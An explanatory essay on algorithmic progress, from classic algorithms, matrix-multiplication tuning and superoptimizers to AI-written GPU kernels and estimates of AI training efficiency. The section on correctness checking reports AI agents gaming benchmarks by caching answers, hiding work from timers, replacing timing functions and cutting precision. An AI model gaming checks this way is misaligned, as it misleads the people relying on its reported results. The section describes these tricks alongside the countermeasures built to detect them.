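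The best algorithm may also depend on whether time or memory is scarcer. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a trade-off between the two in 17% of algorithm families. In nearly 80%, no algorithm after the first had slowed the growth of memory use with input size. The paper suggests that memory use may be harder to reduce than running time, or that the first algorithm is more often already optimal in memory than in time.

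### Did algorithms slow down when hardware did?

Hanson suggested that better hardware leads to better algorithms, which would explain why the two had improved at similar rates. Mixed-integer programming fits this pattern well. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the gain from software at about 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, and the gain from hardware at about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015.

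He predicted that algorithms that run one step at a time would improve more slowly once serial hardware did. Tithi (2015), in *Engineering High-performance Parallel Algorithms with Applications to Bioinformatics*, says processor clock speeds levelled off at the start of the 2000s. According to MIT News, chip makers then put more processing units on each chip instead. But the slowdown in algorithms began much earlier. About a third of the known families improved in the 1970s, and the share had fallen to 7% by the 2010s. Serial hardware was still improving quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, so its slowdown can't have started the decline.

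Much of the decline probably happened because there was less left to improve. In the 2010s, about eight of the roughly 40 families that hadn't already reached their bound improved. That is about one in five, compared with more than one in three in the 1970s. Improvement became less common even where there still seemed to be room, but this drop is much smaller than the drop from a third to 7% among all families.

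Parallel algorithms don't follow the hardware closely either. In *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, Tontici (2024) found that more problems have had parallel improvements than serial ones since the 1980s, a pattern that began about twenty years before ordinary chips moved to multiple cores. Li and colleagues found that progress in parallel algorithms also peaked in the 1980s, whereas Hanson expected it to continue at the old rate.

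However, textbook algorithms are a poor test of Hanson's explanation that faster computers let researchers try more ideas, because a mathematician can prove on paper that a method takes $n\log n$ steps. Commercial planning programs are a better test because their developers try many small changes on large collections of real problems.

The evidence from linear programming for Hanson's prediction is mixed. Bixby wrote in 2017 that algorithms for linear programming had made little progress since 2004, soon after clock speeds levelled off. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports further progress since then from graphics processors, which are highly parallel. Both facts fit the prediction. But Bixby also says that practitioners consider linear programming a solved problem, so developers may have had less reason to work on it.

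On Bixby's figures, mixed-integer solvers became about 1.6 times faster each year from 2009 to 2017, compared with 1.9 times before. He compared the solvers on a computer with four processing units, so better use of parallel hardware may have contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a comparison of planning programs from about 2001 and 2020, and reports that algorithms were still advancing rapidly while hardware gains had stalled. These programs evidently didn't need faster hardware to keep improving, though it may well help people find better algorithms.

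Hanson may also have had less of a coincidence to explain than he thought. Nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families barely improved, and 14% improved vastly faster than hardware, so similar rates in a few well-known fields could partly be due to which fields people looked at.

Problem size could explain some of the rest. Suppose a new algorithm takes $n$ steps where the old one took $n^2$, so that it is faster by a factor of $n$. If computers become 1,000 times faster, people using the new algorithm can solve problems 1,000 times as large in the same time, and its advantage on those problems is 1,000 times what it was. Anyone comparing the two algorithms on the problems of the day would conclude that software had improved as much as hardware, although nobody had invented a new algorithm. In the talk that Gill summarises, Lynch made the general point that algorithmic gains depend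 on problem size and are therefore closely tied to hardware. If this effect is large, much of the measured progress in software would stop as soon as computers stopped getting faster.

### Why past gains don't show how much is left

Past progress in linear programming has been a poor guide to later progress. According to Bixby, people in the mid-1980s thought the software had improved about as much as it could. It then became 43,500 times faster on the planning problem between 1988 and 2003. If its speed had kept doubling every year, it would have become another 8,000 times faster by 2017, but there was little further progress.

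Even steady progress is consistent with almost any upper limit on efficiency. Extrapolation is especially risky in fields chosen for their fast progress, since some of that speed may have come from luck or a backlog of unused ideas. Mixed-integer programming had such a backlog. Mathematicians had published many of the relevant methods by 1987, but most commercial programs didn't use them until a new generation appeared in 1998.

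Past gains give a lower bound on how far older programs were from the limit. Mixed-integer programming had been commercially viable since about 1970, yet on Bixby's problems the software of 1991 was still at least a million times less efficient than it could have been. Decades of commercial use are therefore weak evidence that a program is close to its limit.

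## Experiments that improve the program while the computer stays the same

In most long records of progress, software and hardware improved together, and researchers had to estimate the share of each. An experimenter can avoid this problem by timing successive versions of a program on the same computer. The computer's peak speed, the number of operations it would do each second if every part were always busy, then shows how much faster the program could still get without doing fewer operations.

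### From six hours to 0.39 seconds

The best-known experiment of this kind multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) takes a class at MIT through it one change at a time. The machine was a rented server with 18 cores, or processing units, which together could do at most 836 billion floating-point operations per second. The textbook method needs about 137 billion operations, so no version of it could finish on this machine in less than 0.16 seconds.

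Leiserson's first version was a short Python program that took almost six hours and ran at less than 0.001% of the computer's peak speed.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup from this change | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Rewritten in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| Rewritten in C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler told to optimise | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
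| All 18 cores in use | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 | 9.2% |
| Blocks of many sizes | 1.30 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

Python is slow because an interpreter decodes each statement every time the program reaches it. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand. The vector instructions at the other end of the table apply one operation to several numbers at once.

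Reordering the loops changes only the sequence in which the program visits the numbers. The computer stores each matrix row by row and fetches eight neighbouring numbers from memory at a time. A program that moves along a row uses all eight, while one that moves down a column uses only one before jumping 4,096 places ahead. The slowest of the six possible orders took 3,057 seconds, about 17 times as long as the fastest.

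Computing the answer in blocks also reduces memory accesses. Computing one row of the answer, which is 4,096 numbers, takes 16.8 million memory accesses because the program has to go through the whole second matrix. A 64-by-64 block also contains 4,096 numbers but takes only 528,384 accesses, because the program reuses numbers it has already fetched. Leiserson found good block sizes by trying several. The first version with blocks of many sizes took 94 seconds, because it cut the problem into pieces so small that the bookkeeping took longer than the arithmetic.

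Together, the changes made the program 53,292 times faster. Leiserson, Neil Thompson and others published a version of the experiment in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020). Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the total speedup for that version as 62,806-fold, including a factor of 47 from moving from Python to C. Leiserson warned the students that they wouldn't generally see gains this large. Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to divide among cores, and few people who care about speed would write it as loops in Python. For real applications, many publications report gains of 10- to 100-fold from tuning code to a parallel processor.

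The final program runs at 41.7% of peak, so it can become at most 2.4 times faster if it keeps doing the same arithmetic. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, found that the first multiplication in a run is slower than the rest, and that on later ones Intel's professional library takes about 0.30 seconds, or roughly 55% of peak. The library had seemed slower than the final program when it was timed at 0.41 seconds.

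The computer's peak speed limits how fast it can do arithmetic, but a better method may need less arithmetic. Programmers have used matrix multiplication methods like Strassen's to beat Intel's library by more than 15%, though with some loss of accuracy. For matrices of this size, OpenAI's lower bound allows at most a 1,024-fold cut in multiplications and divisions, but no known method comes close to that.

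### New hardware brings new waste

Schardl, who co-wrote the 2020 article, repeated the experiment on a newer server with 48 cores and peak performance 5.5 times as high. The best version that relied on the compiler took 0.82 seconds, longer than the comparable program had taken on the old machine. It reached 3.6% of peak performance, compared with 23.5% on the old machine. A new version with handwritten vector instructions took 0.052 seconds and reached 57.7% of the peak. It was therefore 16 times as fast on the new machine, a gain that programmers could not have made in advance.

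Schardl also tried a cleverer version that halved how often it had to load numbers by rearranging them inside the processor. It used slightly fewer instructions too, but it ran about 20% slower because all the rearranging had to go through a single part of each core that was also busy with arithmetic. Even experts often can't tell which of two programs is faster without running both.

### Superoptimizers

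Programmers can also let a computer try the alternatives. A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the fastest or shortest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given piece of code. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) traces the idea to Henry Massalin, whose 1987 program tried every combination of a chosen set of instructions, starting with the shortest, until it found one that did the same thing as the original.

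Suppose a program has to change the last 1 in a binary number to 0. A programmer might write a loop that checks the digits one by one from the right. A search through short sequences of instructions would find a way to do it in two instructions. The first subtracts one from the number, and the second keeps only the digits that are 1 both before and after the subtraction. For example, subtracting one from 1100 (twelve) gives 1011. Only the first digit is 1 in both numbers, so the result is 1000.

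If the search covers every possible sequence, the result is certain to be the best, but the number of sequences grows rapidly with their length. With 50 possible instructions at each step, there are about 310 million sequences of five instructions, which a computer that tests a million per second can search in about five minutes. Sequences of ten instructions would take it about 3,000 years. Making the computer 1,000 times faster would add fewer than two instructions to the length it could search in the same time.

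Later superoptimizers gave up the guarantee to handle longer code. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which makes random changes to a program and scores each result for correctness and speed. It usually keeps changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck. STOKE started from unoptimised code and matched or beat the output of gcc, a widely used compiler, with all its optimisations turned on. In some cases it beat code handwritten by experts. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) mentions one practical success, a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, the encryption library.

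STOKE handles only code without loops. Such code always stops, so a checker can in principle establish whether two pieces are equivalent. Turing's result rules this out for programs in general. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), superoptimizers still generally work on fixed fragments of programs. They can remove wasted instructions from a fragment, but such a search could not have turned a program that checks a list one name at a time into binary search, because that improvement requires changing the loop.

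### AI systems that write faster code

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) wrote machine code by playing a game in which each move adds one instruction. It found a program for sorting three items that uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Checking a program like this is easy because three different items have only six possible orders. AlphaDev's routines made sorting in a standard C++ library up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

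AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on much longer programs. Language models propose changes, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become starting points for the next round. It made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by only 1% because training spends most of its time on other things. It also found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that since 1969.

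Much of the work in 2026 has been on kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip. The results depend heavily on how much effort people had already put into the same operation. For example, *AdaExplore* (2026) compares AI-written kernels with both ordinary code and the expert code in FlashInfer, a library for running language models. On a simple operation that rescales a list of numbers, the best AI-written kernel was 1.75 times faster than the expert version. On attention, which lets a language model relate each word to the others, the best one was 18 times faster than code in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for AI programs, but 6.5 times slower than the expert version. Only 11 of the 50 attention kernels passed the correctness checks.

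*FlashInfer-Bench* (January 2026) found a similar pattern. On most matrix and attention workloads, code written by models ran at less than half the speed of the best existing code, but on the rescaling operation it was roughly as fast as code written by people. That operation does little arithmetic and its speed is limited by memory access, so a fairly simple program can run about as fast as the chip allows.

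By July, AI agents working with human help were writing faster kernels than those in FlashInfer, an expert library. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports speedups of 1.12 to 29.68 times across five operations. The largest gains came from restructuring the computation to suit the chip. The 29.68-fold speedup probably means that FlashInfer's kernel was poorly suited to that task, while 1.12 is closer to what one would expect against well-tuned code. Agents working alone produced slower kernels than agents given human-selected references and checks.

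In August, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) described general coding agents that wrote all the kernel code for Nvidia's B200 chip themselves, using a supplied set of reusable optimisation techniques. Its speedups are relative to PyTorch, so they don't show whether the agents outdid experts. In October, *D2K-Bench* (2026) gave five models an expert's design for each of 26 tasks. The share of correct programs rose from 93.1% to 98.5%, and the average performance score rose from 1.46 to 1.95, which suggests that the models had not been finding the best designs on their own.

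### How correctness is checked

An AI rewarded for speed may produce fast code that doesn't do the job. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents optimise 235 kernels taken from real AI models, and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for cheating. Some programs saved the answer they computed during the correctness check and returned it when they were timed. Others hid work where the timer couldn't detect it or replaced the timing functions.

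Lin's team therefore compares each program's output with that of a trusted version on several sets of random inputs, and gives the program fresh copies of the data before every timed run. The team also checks that nobody has altered the timer. A language model checks the code for tricks, and people review any program that might become the new standard for comparison.

Tests don't prove that a kernel is correct for every input. They also have to allow small numerical differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding error slightly. Some submissions exploited this allowance by calculating with less precision than the task required. A reported speedup is therefore less reliable than a superoptimizer's result when a checker has proved the optimized code equivalent to the original.

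### How close chip code is to the hardware limit

Speedups over other programs don't show how much room is left. Nvidia's engineers instead calculate a minimum running time, which they call the "speed of light". A kernel has to do its arithmetic and also move its data to and from memory. Even if it does both at the same time, it can't finish before the slower of the two:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

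Lin's team analyzes a kernel that multiplies two matrices and adds a third. The kernel moves about 126 megabytes, and a B200 can move 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel cannot finish in less time than that.

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) automated this calculation and applied it to 270 test problems on an older Nvidia chip, the H100. The table shows the average ratio of the code's running time to its limit.

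| Type of problem | Ordinary PyTorch code | After PyTorch's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Short sequences of operations | 21.6 | 14.3 |
| Parts of AI models | 54.6 | 47.7 |
| Whole AI models | 10.2 | 4.8 |

The gaps are larger for sequences of operations because ordinary code writes each intermediate result to main memory and reads it back for the next step. A program that combines the operations can keep these results on the chip. On 3,957 workloads with sizes taken from real products, the best code Huang's team had still averaged 10 to 36 times slower than the limit, depending on the category.

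Some of this room for improvement isn't available, because the calculation assumes that everything a program needs to reuse fits on the chip. When Huang's team allowed for the real size of the chip's fast memory, the average gap for single operations fell from 4.3 to 1.9. But the calculation is based only on the amount of data, so a program that takes advantage of repeated values could do less work and finish sooner than the supposed minimum.

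A large speedup also doesn't reliably show that a program is near the limit. In the tests by Lin's team, speedup was almost uncorrelated with closeness to the limit, and a kernel could be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still be more than 10 times slower than the hardware allowed.

People have already closed most of the gap between actual and peak speed for the operations that matter most commercially. FlashAttention, a 2022 method, computes attention in blocks to avoid storing a large table of intermediate results. *AutoKernel* (2026) puts the speedup at two- to fourfold. It reports that FlashAttention's second version reached 50–73% of peak speed on one Nvidia chip and that the third reached 85% on that chip's successor. Better code for the same calculation could make the third version at most 1.18 times faster on the newer chip.

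### Modern chess programs on old computers

Researchers can run a chess program from one decade with the amount of computation available in another. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a program from about two decades later. He estimated from test results that Stockfish could have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation Fritz used, which is equivalent to efficiency doubling about every three and a half years. Over the same period, the cost of computation fell by far more than a factor of 1,000, so on this measure hardware contributed several times as much as software.

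At modern playing strength, however, software seems far more important than hardware. A chess program gains rating points more and more slowly as it gets more computation, and Christiano thought the old programs basically could not reach the 2015 level on any realistic computer.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose the old program gains 50 rating points each time its computation doubles, and the new one gains 70. Suppose also that the new program needs 50 times less computation to reach a rating of 2000. To go from 2000 to 3000, the old program needs about a million times more computation, while the new one needs only about 20,000 times more. The saving from better software therefore grows from 50-fold to about 2,600-fold, even though neither program has changed. If the old program's rating levels off below 3000, no amount of computation will get it there, so the saving at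 that rating has no finite value.

The 50-fold figure is the relevant one for how much potential a 1995 computer had. Stockfish could have run on the machines of the time and beaten their champion, so chess programs in 1995 were at least 1.7 orders of magnitude short of the best possible one for their hardware. This also fits one version of Hanson's account, in which researchers discover an algorithm on later, faster computers but the finished program works on older ones. Machines that are too old, however, don't have enough memory to load the program.

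Christiano deliberately left out later versions of Stockfish that use a neural network. Training such a network takes a great deal of computation before the first game, more than a 1995 team could have carried out, even if the finished program ran well on its computer. Including those versions would probably have raised the 50-fold figure, but part of the gain would have come from the modern hardware used for training.

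### Removing waste and finding new methods

All ten programs in Leiserson's experiment did the same 137 billion operations, so the 53,292-fold speedup came entirely from removing waste. Changing the language made the program 18 times faster, using all the cores made it another 18 times faster, and using memory better made it about 15 times faster again. Compiler settings and vector instructions each multiplied the speed by about 3.3. None of these gains can be repeated on the same machine. For example, a program that already uses all 18 cores has no more to use. In 2020, Leiserson and his coauthors expected gains of this type to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

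Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are new ideas because they reduce the amount of arithmetic. Much of the progress in chess also comes from new ideas, which let modern programs skip more pointless moves and evaluate positions better. FlashAttention belongs partly in both groups. It gives the same answer as before and mainly saves memory reads and writes, but it also needed a new way to calculate attention without having all the intermediate results available at once.

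AI code in ordinary use could run roughly 10 to 30 times faster before reaching the hardware limit, though operations that experts have tuned have much less room to improve. Any larger speedup on the same chips would have to come from programs that need less computation, and a chip's peak speed does not limit how much computation a better program could save.

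## How much more efficient AI training has become, and why

In AI, most of the evidence about methods that need less computation comes from training. Researchers rate an improved training method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs $C$ operations to reach a certain loss or test score and the new one needs $C/f$, the gain is $f$. Retraining old models to measure these gains directly is expensive, so most estimates come from already published models.

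### Estimating the gain from published models

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a test score and track how fast the training compute needed to reach it has fallen over the years. Few models have nearly the same score, so one unusual pair can ruin the estimate. Epoch AI's analyst notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

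*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a single formula to the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more training compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2. The results imply that, for the same compute and the same kind of developer, models from the end of the period had about twice the odds of models from the start. Doubling the odds would otherwise have taken about 7.5 times as much compute, so training efficiency grew roughly 3.5-fold a year from early 2023 to late 2024.

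This method requires measuring how much better the newer models are at equal compute and how much extra compute improves performance. If researchers overestimate how much extra compute helps, they underestimate the efficiency gain, and vice versa.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019 averages about 1.7-fold a year. The first large estimate for language models was much higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to hundreds of models and found a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is an average of 2.5-fold a year, though people usually quote the paper's yearly rate as threefold.

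The formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the result, because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

Whitfill simplifies the formula to show the problem. Suppose the loss depends only on the amount of data $D$ and on a quality factor that grows at a rate $g$ each year:

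$$L = B\,(D\,e^{gt})^{-\beta}$$

Better methods then lower the logarithm of the loss by $\beta g$ each year. Researchers find $g$ by dividing the observed yearly fall by $\beta$, which measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that vary the data but not the methods put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but the 2024 paper's fit put it at about 0.04. If better methods lower the loss by 4% in a year, that is equivalent to using 2.8 times as much data when $\beta$ is 0.04, but only 12% more data when it is 0.37.

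On a first pass, Whitfill thinks the yearly rate may be about nine times too high. Because the rate is in the exponent, correcting it would reduce the total from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

Whitfill does not claim that the true gain was only threefold. The two values of $\beta$ could differ for many reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. The formula overstates progress if laboratories with better methods make do with less data, but understates it if they also have the most data. Whitfill estimated a true rate of 45% a year as 93% in a simulation of the first case and 16.5% in a simulation of the second.

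### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI's analyst, who had co-written the 2024 paper, called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating. The analyst's best guess is still that training software becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Little public data exists on how much compute those stages use, so this part of the guess is especially uncertain.

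The case for a gain of at least several-fold is stronger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. However, developers also train models specifically to do well on tests, so test scores may have risen faster than the models' general ability.

Several other publications from 2026 repeat older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites sixfold, and estimates that better chips, higher spending and better software together raise effective compute tenfold a year, whereas Epoch AI's analyst attributes a tenfold annual increase to software alone.

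*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four sources into a newer estimate of efficiency gains, about 2.5-fold a year. The main source tracks the compute needed to run a trained model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Judging by the prices of openly available models, that compute fell about 3.2-fold a year. The other three sources concern training.

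| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | Progress shared by all developers |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | Mainly the running of finished models |

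These differences compound quickly. Over ten years, 2.5-fold a year comes to about 9,500-fold, and tenfold a year comes to ten billion.

Even if methods improve quickly, most of the progress in the best models can come from added compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the top-scoring models at the start and end of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, while shared methods contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Better methods mattered more for small models. Among large developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold.

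They also found that compute efficiency varied widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, a company's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialised models, but it suggests that many developers could do much better with methods they already have.

### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues used controlled experiments to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, in which a researcher replaces or removes one part of a system and measures how much worse it gets. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, put older parts back in one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss:

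- Changing the point at which the network rescales its internal numbers had given a gain of 1.87-fold.
- A newer rule for adjusting the model during training gave 1.67-fold.
- A better way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.
- A newer version of the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input gave 1.17-fold.
- Different schedules for making the adjustments smaller as training goes on changed the result by less than 5%.

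The combined gain from these changes was much smaller than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from an older design to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old one. For four changes made to transformers after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

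Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Anyone who tested each part this way would overestimate its contribution. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. These figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. In individual runs, the four later changes gave a 2.7-fold gain, much closer to the prediction, and the gain over the old design was 5.9-fold, still far below 21.7.

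They also looked at published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. The estimates are about twofold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each word, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into pieces. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76-fold, which is 290 times less than 22,000. But even 7.9-fold is more than the threefold total that Whitfill's correction implies, so the correction is probably too large.

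### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain could come from scale-dependent improvements, which save more as computation grows. Before transformers, many language models used long short-term memory (LSTM), which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. The part of the loss that training can reduce fell as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers, where $C$ is the computation used.

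This small difference in the exponents has a large effect. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows 18-fold with each halving. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the amounts of computation developers used in 2017, the curves give a ratio of about 77, close to the 60 that the 2024 paper attributed to the same change. By contrast, transformers with and without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

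The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data. Developers following an influential 2020 rule would put most of any extra computation into the model. With 100 times more computation, they would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. Researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. The old rule's split gets worse as training runs grow, so correcting it saves more computation in larger runs.

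Extending these results to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

Replacing LSTMs with transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Because these gains multiply, logarithms are used to compare their shares of the total. On that measure, the switch to transformers accounts for 72%, and the first two changes, which both depend on scale, together account for 88%. The three factors multiply to about 3,400, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

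If a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, measured efficiency can rise every year even when nobody discovers anything, so a steady rise is poor evidence that researchers are still finding better methods. Suppose every developer uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only makes the training runs larger. The method then becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

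### How far the experiments can be extended

These experiments were tiny by industry standards. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. According to Epoch AI, none of the runs used more than $10^{18}$ operations, and the LSTM runs used fewer than $10^{17}$. The revised paper extends the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and the first version extended them to $10^{23}$, where the total gain exceeded 20,000-fold. Both estimates therefore depend on the LSTM curve holding over five or six orders of magnitude where nobody tested it.

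A small error in the exponents would make a large difference over that distance. If the gap between them were 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured result at $10^{16}$ operations. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The estimate for the second scale-dependent change is calculated on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 rule.

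On the other hand, the 88% share may be too low, because the estimate counts mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with scale.

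The experiments give good evidence that transformers gain more from extra computation than LSTMs do, since the difference is visible in the measured range. The size of this advantage at the scale of a commercial model is much less certain.

### Was it mostly better data?

The experiments on LSTMs and transformers can't measure the contribution of better data, because they evaluated every model by its loss on the same collection of text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most algorithmic progress, though he sees signs that new network designs and training methods have recently started to contribute more.

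Epoch AI's analyst finds much of this convincing. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, and they now spend billions of dollars on data.

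Patel and Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

The two gains again combined to less than their product, which would be about 44-fold. Changing both at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a score for the recipe to a score for the data explains 88% of the variation in test results. The gains could still overlap substantially when measured in computation.

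The result may not hold for large models. A small model can't learn much, so removing bad text helps it a lot. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run then has to repeat many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested a filter that kept about 10% of a collection used to train image models. It helped at small scale but hurt at large scale, after the model had seen each example dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that with enough computation, not filtering at all may work best. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks as computation increases, whereas the gain from transformers grows.

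Some gains from data also come from computation that nobody counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained on a larger one's output, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The same problem arises when models are trained on text written by AI.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale dependence can explain much of the fall in loss between 2012 and 2023. But as Epoch AI's analyst points out, models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily. The rival experiments also measured different things. Gundlach's team held the data constant and measured loss, while Patel and Han varied the data and measured test scores, at a scale too small for the transformer's later improvements to have their full effect.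 Patel and Han note that many of those improvements mainly keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure.

### What would happen if computers stopped growing

If most gains depend on scale, past rates of progress greatly overstate what better software could do on fixed hardware. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Tillman compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, when training runs were growing, with a 155-fold gain if every run had used $10^{18}$ operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and would have doubled about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so without a discovery of that size, progress would have been far slower still.

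For even smaller runs of $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from software could be only 20-fold. They expect ten years of ordinary chip improvements to yield a gain of about 32-fold, so at that scale hardware would have improved more than software.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show how progress could stop. In the model, capability is $C = \min(A,T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the methods and $T$ is the training compute. With 100 units of compute, improving the methods from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving them from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

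The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the real world works this way. Developers expected to have ever larger computers, so they looked for methods that suit large computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for ways to make better use of the chips they have, as some university laboratories already do. The historical record can't show how well that would work, because the industry has never had to try it for long.

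Tillman adds that excellent undiscovered methods may exist for today's largest computers, since researchers have only recently had machines large enough to test them. If so, scale dependence could leave software a lot of room to improve after the hardware stops growing, even though it makes past progress look slower.

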